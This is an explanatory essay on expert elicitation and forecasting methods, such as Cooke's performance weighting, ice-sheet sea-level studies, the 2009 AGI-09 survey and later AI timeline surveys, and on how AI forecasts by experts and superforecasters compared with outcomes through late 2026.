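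The performance weights produced narrower, more informative distributions, which made up for slightly worse calibration. On the questions left out, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A test on two questions can also show little about accuracy, so narrowness counts for more than it does in the full model. An organiser who mainly fears overconfidence could choose equal weights based on the same results.

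CCSP notes that some decision scientists doubt whether weighting experts in this way is advisable. One reason is that the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every combination of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Replacing a few seed questions could therefore shift all the weight to a different expert. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

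Researchers used 49 studies to test the suspicion that experts' scores are mostly luck. For each study, they made 1,000 imaginary panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts, which removes any lasting difference in skill. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average accuracy should be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

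An organiser can believe that experts differ in skill but still weight them equally, doubting that ten questions will show which ones are better. Cooke and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that equal weighting falsely assumes all experts are equally good.

The benefit also depends on having at least one good expert. When the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, the combined score with performance weights was typically 2.1 times the score with equal weights. When it was lower, the ratio was 1.2. In a study of antibiotic resistance in Spain, both pools had accuracy scores below 0.0001, and no choice of weights can make such a panel accurate. Good experts are uncommon. Only 133 of the 516 experts in the 49 studies scored at least 0.05.

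### Melting ice sheets

The best-known climate elicitations to use Cooke's model are about the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. For the first, Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, invited 26 leading specialists in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. Bamber and Aspinall based the weights on four seed questions and wrote that more would have been better. (Cooke's later tables list 11 seed values for this study, perhaps because the experts answered separately for different ice sheets.)

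In the second study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) brought 22 experts to two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. This is the study whose sea-level estimates Lorenz and Fritz tried to reproduce with language models. The organisers fixed the amount of warming in each question, as Zickfeld and colleagues had done for the Atlantic circulation. They gave weight only to experts with an accuracy score above 0.01.

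| Study | Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 3.5 °C, the experts' own forecast | 29 cm | 10 to 84 cm |
| 2019 | 2 °C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 2019 | 5 °C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

Adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers raises the 95% quantile for sea-level rise under 5 °C of warming to more than 2 metres. The 2019 range for 2 °C is slightly wider than the 2013 range for a much warmer world, and Bamber and colleagues conclude from this that the experts had become less certain. This could be because research had drawn attention to new ways for ice to collapse. The panel and the questions had also changed, however, so some of the difference may not come from new science.

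The experts also judged how closely the processes were linked. For example, if Greenland sheds far more ice into the sea than expected, surface melting may well be extreme too. An analyst who treats the processes as unrelated will underestimate the chance that several are extreme at once. Including the links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The first study shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts how likely it was that recent ice loss was a long-term trend rather than natural variation. With equal weights, the average answer was about 60% in both the 2010 and 2012 surveys. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

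Critics focused on the upper end of the sea-level range. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal reanalysed the study and objected that it had hardly discussed the experts' strong disagreement. When they treated all the experts equally, the 95% quantile fell from 84 to 53 cm. They also found that this quantile depended on the lowest value allowed by the curve fitted to the pooled answers, a value no expert had judged. Changing only that assumption could raise the quantile to 117 cm or lower it to 70 cm.

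In their 2016 reply, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke pointed out that this reanalysis amounted to averaging quantiles, the method that had failed in 18 of 33 panels. That is a good reason to distrust the figure of 53 cm. They accepted that other choices of curve are possible and left them for later work, so the 84 cm is also a rough figure.

The IPCC has used such results cautiously. Its 2013 report did not base its projections on the first elicitation. For high emissions, it gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets, while Bamber and colleagues' 2019 results imply an upper end of 94 cm for similar warming. In 2021 the panel again kept elicited values out of its main projections, but it used the 2019 study, together with simulations of collapsing ice cliffs, for a separate low-confidence projection. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83%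 quantile of that projection as 1.61 metres of total sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The corresponding figure in the main projection was about 1 metre. Planners who can tolerate some risk can use the main range, while those protecting a nuclear power station can look at the low-confidence projection.

### Seed questions for AI forecasters

Seed questions should resemble the real ones as closely as possible. Cooke gives examples from earlier studies.

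| What the organisers wanted to know | What the seed questions asked |
|---|---|
| How a pollutant spreads over long distances | Results of experiments at short distances |
| How people respond to a dose | How animals respond to a dose |
| Investment returns over a quarter | Returns over a week |
| Deaths from long-term exposure to air pollution | Deaths in weeks with unusually dirty air |

One question gave experts the average level of particles in London's air in 2000 and the level in the dirtiest week. The experts estimated the ratio of deaths in that week to deaths in an average week. They couldn't answer from memory, but their knowledge of air pollution helped them estimate it.

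AI forecasters know most published benchmark scores or can look them up, so organisers need answers that nobody on the panel has seen. Some could come from tests that a laboratory or university has run but not yet published. Others could come from events in the next few months. For the trial of 50 month-long research projects, an organiser might ask:

- how many of 20 unpublished week-long projects a current model completes
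- how long skilled people took, on average, to finish those projects
- the longest software task that the next model METR tests can complete half the time
- how much the largest data-centre companies report spending next quarter
- how far the price of a given level of performance falls in six months.

Company employees may already know the answers to some of the questions used to score experts. A high score would then reflect their access to information and would be weak evidence of how well they can judge the 2030s. The organiser should leave out those questions for everyone, since Cooke's scores are easiest to compare when all the experts have answered the same ones.

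A bigger difficulty is that AI results tend to rise together, while Cooke's accuracy score treats the seed questions as independent. Suppose all ten questions are about benchmark scores at the end of the year, and in November a company releases a far better model than anyone expected. All ten true values could lie above an expert's 95% quantiles, and the expert's accuracy score would be practically zero. A well-calibrated expert should expect a surprise of that size about one time in twenty, so this is one miss counted ten times. Organisers can reduce the problem by spreading the questions over different dates, companies and subjects, including some whose answers don't depend on new models.

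### Should short-term skill decide a long-term forecast?

Even good seed questions test forecasts for the next few months, while the milestone may be decades away. An expert can predict next quarter's results well by extending recent trends, but the date of a distant milestone depends on whether those trends last, which the seed questions hardly test. Cooke and colleagues' evidence doesn't address this problem, because it shows only that weights from some seed questions work on other seed questions from the same study. In AI, forecasters' short-term accuracy has so far shown little correlation with their long-term views.

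The air-pollution study relied on a similar extrapolation, from deaths in a single week to deaths after years of exposure. But both cases involve the same lungs and particles, so there is a physical reason for knowledge of one to help with the other. It is harder to say what connects next quarter's benchmark scores with a missing insight or a change in regulation in 2040.

The choice of weights could easily determine the result. In the example with experts A and B, equal weights gave a median of 2040. If A did better on the seed questions and received 90% of the weight, the median would be about 2032, whereas giving B 90% would make it about 2057. Two or three surprises in the next six months could move the forecast by 25 years, even if neither expert changed their mind about the milestone.

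Seed questions are more useful for finding experts whose ranges are far too narrow. Overconfident experts tend to be overconfident on many kinds of question, so someone whose 90% ranges miss seven of ten short-term answers probably gives ranges that are too narrow for 2040 as well. The facilitator can then challenge that expert's upper and lower bounds harder.

For a distant AI milestone, it seems best to average the experts' probabilities with equal weights, then repeat the calculation without experts whose accuracy scores are below 0.01. Excluding those experts hardly matters if the two medians are close, but if they are far apart, the organiser should publish both, along with each expert's curve and seed-question score.

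## The 2009 survey that carried the aerosol method to human-level AI

In March 2009, researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence met in Washington, D.C., for the AGI-09 conference. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 of the participants when AI would reach four milestones, and reported the answers in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Baum writes on a web page about the paper that they adapted their questions from several earlier elicitations, in particular Morgan, Adams and Keith's study of aerosols.

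Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article about the results, list the milestones:

- passing the Turing test, in which a machine talks with people and tries to convince them that it is human
- matching a third-grade pupil, aged about nine, at solving problems
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

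### What survived from the aerosol study

The questionnaire kept the climate scientists' way of recording and displaying uncertainty but replaced or dropped most of their procedure for eliciting it.

| Feature | Aerosol study and related climate interviews | AGI-09 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Forcing in watts per square metre, in four parts and in total | Dates of four milestones | Replaced |
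| Form of answer | Probability distribution | Best estimate, plus dates for 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% | Kept |
| Scenarios | Fixed paths of carbon dioxide or forcing, for questions about the future | Present or much higher funding; three kinds of developer | Kept in a simpler form |
| Setting | Individual questioning, often for hours | Paper questionnaire | Replaced |
| Challenge to extremes | Interviewer asks how a more extreme value could occur | Follow-up questions by email | Mostly dropped |
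| Experts | Leading scientists from the main schools of thought | People at one specialist conference | Replaced |
| Display of results | Each expert separately | Each participant separately | Kept |

The best thing the survey inherited was its answer format, in which each participant gave five points on a distribution, two more than most later AI surveys have asked for. The organisers also listed participants in the same order on their charts of dates and of dangers, so readers can check whether the people who expected AI soonest also feared it most.

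The four aerosol effects add up to a total, which helped to locate the disagreement among experts. The switch from forcings to milestones lost this advantage, because the four milestones don't add up to a total. Each is a different idea of what human-level AI would look like, and an expert's date for one barely constrains the dates for the others.

A paper form also leaves no interviewer to ask an expert how a milestone could take until 2150. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) points out that Participant 17 apparently took "best guess" to mean something other than the median. An interviewer would have noticed this and asked about it. The organisers did send individual follow-up questions, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that 18 of the 21 participants answered them. The answers included useful reasons, but they came after the participants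 had given their dates.

According to CCSP, designers of climate protocols usually start with many more questions than experts have the patience to answer, then cut the list to the essential ones. The AGI-09 questionnaire was still broad, with questions on whether the first human-level AI would have a body, which of eight technical approaches would produce it, whether it would need a quantum computer and whether a simulated brain would be conscious. People who answer questions on so many topics on one form have little time to think about the 90% date for any milestone.

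Eleven of the participants worked in universities, including six doctoral students. Eight were researchers at companies or independent organisations, one was an administrator at a non-profit and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Morgan's group would probably not have chosen most of them as leading authorities, but few established AI researchers worked on human-level AI in 2009.

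### The dates and the dispute over their order

The participants' median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the 50% dates for two of the other milestones as 2030 for third-grade schoolwork and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

Participants disagreed widely around these medians. One participant read the shares off the published chart in a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). About 42% of the group, or nine people, expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and 38% expected third-grade ability in the same period. Another blogger, in a post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), counted 15 people who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s.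 Eleven expected superhuman intelligence by the 2040s, while nine answered "never". In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland noted that seven people expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and five of those expected superhuman intelligence along with it.

Participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone. To the organisers' surprise, they disagreed about the order of the other three, which were passing the Turing test, passing a third-grade exam and doing Nobel-quality science. Children can chat long before anyone can do Nobel-quality science, but some participants argued that the Turing test would be harder for a machine, because it would also have to hide its superior abilities and fake human irrationality, boredom and emotion. Another participant thought that better language software might pass a third-grade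 exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

These are good arguments, and collecting them was probably the most useful thing the survey did. They also show that the participants had different tests in mind. The blogger who took part had always assumed that the judges would know enough about psychiatry, brain function and AI to expose a weak machine quickly. Participants had to guess which version of the test the organisers meant unless they asked. According to AI Impacts, the organisers told those who asked to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one with tricks.

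Readers of the paper have disagreed about what its Turing test milestone means. Müller and Bostrom write that the survey's organisers assumed the test captures all intelligent human behaviour. AI Impacts concludes that the organisers had ordinary social conversation in mind, because they remarked that one might expect Nobel-level science to take much longer. A machine could manage ordinary conversation decades before it matched all intelligent human behaviour.

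### A hundred billion dollars, or one

The survey also asked when the milestones would arrive if AGI research received $100 billion a year. This was the kind of conditional question climate scientists used, with money in place of carbon dioxide. Because of a typing error, the form sometimes gave the amount as $1 billion.

The participants moved their dates by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which money can't buy. Others expected very large funding to turn researchers into administrators or to strengthen whichever approach was already dominant. Several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded 1980s programme that followed a single approach and failed. They preferred giving many groups modest grants.

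The typing error makes the result harder to interpret. If the people who read "$1 billion" instead of "$100 billion" moved their dates less than the others, the survey understated the expected effect of the larger sum. Some participants also thought $100 billion was far more than anyone could use. One participant, a blogger, believed that a well-designed project could "almost certainly" succeed in ten years with $2 to 4 billion. An interviewer would have asked the blogger to explain how such a project might fail.

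Goertzel and colleagues argue that the participants' doubts were very likely sincere, since the participants would have gained most from the money. That is true of a larger budget in general, but a single crash programme might have backed a rival approach, while small grants for many groups would have suited people with ideas outside the mainstream.

The participants estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a private company. Four people put it above 60% for all three developers. Only four gave the same probability for all three, and the rest disagreed about which would be the most dangerous. Some worried about the AI itself and others about the people controlling it.

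"Negative to humanity" could mean extinction or mass unemployment, so nobody can tell how much of the experts' disagreement was about the facts. One participant predicted that within thirty years computers would do nearly all skilled intellectual work for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate most decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues counted this as disruptive but not necessarily bad, though another expert could have counted the same future as a disaster.

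### What had happened by late 2026

Machines have passed short versions of the Turing test. *artificial general intelligence* (2026), a blog's overview, reports that in a 2024 experiment judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of these five-minute conversations.

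If a five-minute test is enough, the milestone arrived about 15 years before the median date. That doesn't show that the participants were badly calibrated, because a straight line between their 10% date of 2020 and their 50% date of 2040 gives a 20% chance by 2025. The nine people who expected it between 2019 and 2029 can claim to have been right. But the organisers had recommended the one-hour version because a chatbot might pass the shorter one, and five-minute results can't resolve that concern.

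The schoolwork milestone is easier to judge if it means a written exam. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Software had therefore gone well past third-grade exams at least seven years before the median date of 2030. A nine-year-old can also tie shoelaces and clear a table, which supports the view of the participant who thought language software might pass such an exam without a child's intelligence. The organisers' magazine article describes the milestone as solving problems as well as a pupil, while the survey's results concern passing an online test.

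Whether AI has reached the milestone of Nobel-quality science depends on how much of the work it has to do itself. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but human scientists chose the problem and designed the system. By late 2026, AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. AI has probably reached the milestone, nearly twenty years before the group's median of 2045, if all it requires is results as important as those that win prizes. These results don't show that AI can run a laboratory for years without human direction, which a stricter reading of the milestone would require.

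Superhuman intelligence can't be scored, because the survey's short description doesn't specify how many abilities a machine would need beyond chess, which computers already played better than any human in 2009. An organiser could make the Turing test and the school exam scorable by choosing one version of each, but would have to choose before looking at the answers.

AI has at least passed the short Turing test and the school exam in the order that the medians implied. People who expected AI to do science before it could convincingly imitate a human may still be right about the harder test they had in mind.

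The participants' views on money look worse. They expected a huge increase in funding to make little difference, but it seems to have made a large one. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres and chips, the kind of concentrated spending the participants distrusted. Most of it paid for larger versions of similar designs, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and these systems passed the tests described above. The comparison is not exact, because the money came years later than the survey's scenario assumed, and investors spent more as AI improved. The participants were also partly right about ideas, since a small team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, before the largest investments.

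The experts were not much better at predicting which technical approach would succeed. No single approach had strong support from more than a few experts, and the largest group favoured probability theory. A strong majority thought that a design combining several approaches would do better than any one alone. Some people might consider a language model that uses a search engine and writes its own programs to be such a combination, but others would call it one neural network with tools.

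### Too few people, or the wrong ones?

Twenty-one answers are too few to estimate a median precisely. If the participants had been a random sample of AGI researchers, there would be about a 97% chance that the field's median lay between the sixth-earliest and the sixth-latest answer. For the Turing test, the bloggers' counts imply that the sixth-earliest answer was 2029 or earlier and the sixth-latest was 2050 or later. The sample was therefore consistent with a field median anywhere in a range of more than twenty years.

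This would matter less if the aim were to show the range of responsible opinion. The aerosol study had that aim and only 24 experts, but they covered the main schools of thought about aerosols. People who pay to attend a conference on AGI mostly think it is achievable, and AI Impacts thinks they were probably selected for optimism about when it would arrive. Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers and also an enthusiast, joked in the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday.

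Gruetzemacher and colleagues found good evidence of such a difference in 2018, when they surveyed people at three AI conferences. Those at an event that included the annual AGI conference expected human tasks to become automatable sooner than people at the two mainstream conferences did. They also gave narrower ranges, so a sample of AGI specialists may underestimate both the time remaining and the uncertainty.

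A biased sample can still produce accurate forecasts. If the milestones are read loosely, the AGI-09 medians were too late, whereas critics feared they were too early. This supports the participants only weakly, because on stricter readings most of the dates cannot yet be judged.

Baum and colleagues concluded that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. The survey supports this modest conclusion, which requires only that some informed people have reasons to give that possibility a fair chance. Every participant gave at least a 10% chance that some milestone would arrive within a few decades.

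The magazine article went further and said that the results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. In one of those polls, people at AI@50, a 2006 conference that many prominent AI researchers attended, estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to unpublished answers that Müller and Bostrom obtained, 50 of the 123 people said it would take more than 50 years, 50 said "never", and only 23 expected it by 2056. The question was more demanding than the Turing test, but the difference is too large to call agreement.

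### From 21 people to thousands

Later surveys questioned more people in less detail. At the next conference with available survey results, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants two questions and received 60 replies. Nearly half of respondents expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*.

Müller and Bostrom wanted opinions from outside this circle. In 2012 and 2013 they approached about 550 people in four groups, including the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies. They asked only four short questions about AI and three about the respondent to get a high response rate. They avoided established terms that might put some people off and used "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

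| Survey | Respondents | What they were dating | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011, Winter Intelligence Conference | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions | 2040 |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 | Every task | 2061 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
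| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom's 50% and 90% dates, 2040 and 2075, are the same as those for the Turing test in 2009. The match is less striking because 72 of the 170 replies came from people from AGI conferences. Comparing groups also showed two differences that a survey of one conference could not have found. The median 50% date among the most-cited authors was later, at 2050. The groups differed more about the danger, with the AGI group giving an average 24% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

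A larger survey can still miss the sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied. Three answered, and all of them expected the milestone earlier than the average for their groups. This gives no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three people are too few to settle the matter. In an elicitation of 12 scientists, the organisers would have made sure to include somebody like Dreyfus and spent a day finding out why he disagreed.

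Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions and were not trying to get well-founded predictions. In the invitation to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts estimated that the survey would take about 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". That is too little time to review the evidence, sort cards and defend an upper limit, as experts did in the interviews about the Atlantic circulation, which took five to seven hours.

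Large samples let organisers give different wordings to random groups, compare professions and countries, and follow opinion over several years, none of which the climate interviewers could do. Some organisers have also brought back parts of the older method. Gruetzemacher and colleagues added four questions that would be settled within about three years, such as whether an AI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, to see how good their respondents were at forecasting. These resemble Cooke's seed questions, though four are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

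## Checking AI forecasts against what happened

The AGI-09 forecasts are hard to score because each milestone could mean several things. Organisers have since written many AI questions with clearer answers and nearer deadlines, and enough of these have resolved to allow a first check of the forecasters' accuracy.

### Three ways to keep score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is still the usual score for yes-or-no events. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is

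(p − o)²

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each event, it squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. These squares are then averaged, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first one happens. The squares are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, for a Brier score of about 0.14. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

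Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Saying 10% or 50% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

For a distribution, organisers can score each quantile. If t is the share of probability below the quantile, q is the stated value and y is the true value, the quantile score is

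t × (y − q) if the true value is above q

(1 − t) × (q − y) if the true value is below q

Suppose two experts forecast the longest software task that AI will be able to complete by a certain date, and the answer turns out to be 10 hours.

| | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's forecast in hours | 2 | 4 | 8 | |
| Expert A's score | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
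| Expert B's forecast in hours | 4 | 8 | 16 | |
| Expert B's score | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

Lower scores are better, so B did better. This rule is also proper. At the 75% quantile, each hour by which the truth exceeds the forecast adds three times as much to the score as each hour by which it falls short. Experts therefore minimize their expected score by stating the value that they think the truth is three times as likely to fall below as above.

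The simplest check, which the surprise index also uses, is to count how many outcomes fall outside the stated ranges. If four of an expert's ten 90% ranges miss the truth, the expert was probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would miss four or more only about 1% of the time, provided the questions are unrelated. But an expert who knows nothing could still get the expected nine out of ten right by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

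Sometimes the ranges show overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked website readers for 90% ranges on AI questions, including how well the best system would do in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the result, whatever it is.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those 38 questions. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants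 had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
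| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question has a straightforward yes-or-no answer. A person who gave it 2.3% would have a Brier score of 0.95, and a person who gave it 8.6% would have 0.84, both of which are very poor.

The other three figures are harder to interpret because nobody chose those exact scores in advance. They presumably give the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give such results a 50% chance on average, since half of all outcomes should be above the forecaster's median. The experts averaged 30% on the three benchmarks, a modest miss. The superforecasters averaged 12%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

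Overall, however, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters on questions in their own fields. This is partly because they expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

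Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. But a forecast of no change must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot.

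The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. For example, suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and answer 2, 7, 9, 15 and 30. Their errors average 7.4, but their median is off by only 1 because some guessed too high and others too low. But the tournament's medians did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that they beat a forecast of no change. A median also can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as dismissing the chance of an olympiad gold.

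The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risks they expected by 2100. Perhaps 38 questions are too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, or predicting the next three years is a different skill from predicting the next eighty. Either way, the result doesn't support weighting long-term forecasts by short-term accuracy.

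### LEAP and the Riemann hypothesis

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 as a three-year survey with monthly rounds to track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. For many questions, panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They also explain their answers, using 92 words on average. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far less than the climate scientists spent in their interviews but more than most AI surveys require.

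In August and September 2025, 277 of the experts estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median estimate was 60%. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

The event came about a year later, on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as an example of an insight nobody can schedule. Alpöge chose the general direction and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed four independent computer checks. In September, OpenAI's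 agents had also resolved a version of another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

LEAP's wording worked well here because nobody has to decide whether Claude solved the problem or only helped. Forecasters had thought so early a result unlikely. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind. Todd, a writer on AI and LEAP panellist, had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Victoria Bazir puts the panel's own probability for 2030 at 20% in an article on LEAP.

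| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, top quarter of experts, by 2040 | 81% or more | 0.04 or less |
| LEAP, median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |
| LEAP, bottom quarter of experts, by 2040 | 30% or less | 0.49 or more |
| LEAP, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Todd, by December 2027 | 7% | 0.86 |

The median expert's forecast looks good on the 2040 question and poor on the 2030 one, although the same event settles both. With a long deadline, a forecast can look accurate even if the expert expected progress to be much slower than it was. The result also depends on how the question defines "solved". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, waits at least two years and requires publication and general acceptance before it considers a prize. If Todd's question had required the prize, the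 answer would be "no" and the 7% forecast would look excellent.

LEAP's experts also underestimated the pace of progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days. Their median forecast was a score of 75% by 2030, while the public's was 50%. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026.

Their programming forecast also appears to have been too low, but this is less clear. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20%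 would solve five or more about one time in six. The institute also counts the highest score that any model achieves, so a lucky result stands even if later models do worse on new problems.

### Task lengths in 2026

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the longest software task AI completes 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over 3 hours.

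*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures for November. Public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. LEAP's question uses an 80% success rate, so these figures can't settle it directly. But the experts' median would be right only if the 80% figure grew by about a tenth between May and December. If it doubles as quickly as the 50% figure, that growth takes about two weeks, so the median was almost certainly too low. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October this still seemed on track.

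Half of all outcomes should be above a well-calibrated median, so one median that is too low does not show bad calibration. An outcome above the 75% quantiles of far more than a quarter of the experts would count against the panel.

The measurements are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value behind a 3-hour result could then be between 1.3 and 7 hours. Organisers should therefore ask experts to forecast the figure METR will report, and treat the trend as better evidence than any single point on it.

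This uncertainty can also make forecasters change their minds too quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who had joined METR decided only a month later that some of their 14 January predictions had been much too conservative. The longest measured task was about 5 hours when they made the predictions, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours. But METR's range for that model extended as low as 5 hours, so the evidence for a sudden jump was still weak. Later results have supported the forecaster's new view.

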